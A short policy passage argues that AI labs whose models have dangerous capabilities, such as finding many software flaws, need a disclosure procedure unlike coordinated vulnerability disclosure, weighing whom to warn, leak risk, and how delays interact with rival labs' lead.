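Dangerous capabilities need a different procedure. Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the company that makes it and give it time, often 90 days, to release a fix before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A lab whose model can find thousands of such flaws could similarly warn the government and the maintainers of important software before announcing or releasing the model.

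But nobody can patch a model's capabilities the way they patch a software flaw. Fixing the software a model has broken into does not stop the model from finding other flaws, and there may be no quick fix when a model can help someone make biological weapons. The lab or agency must also choose whom to warn first, which gives some companies a head start, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

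The delay also has to be shorter than the lab's lead. If a rival is two months behind, a six-month delay will leave defenders unprepared when the rival releases its own model. The first lab may not know how close its rivals are, but an agency that receives confidential reports from all the labs would. It could tell defenders to prepare faster without revealing which lab was catching up.
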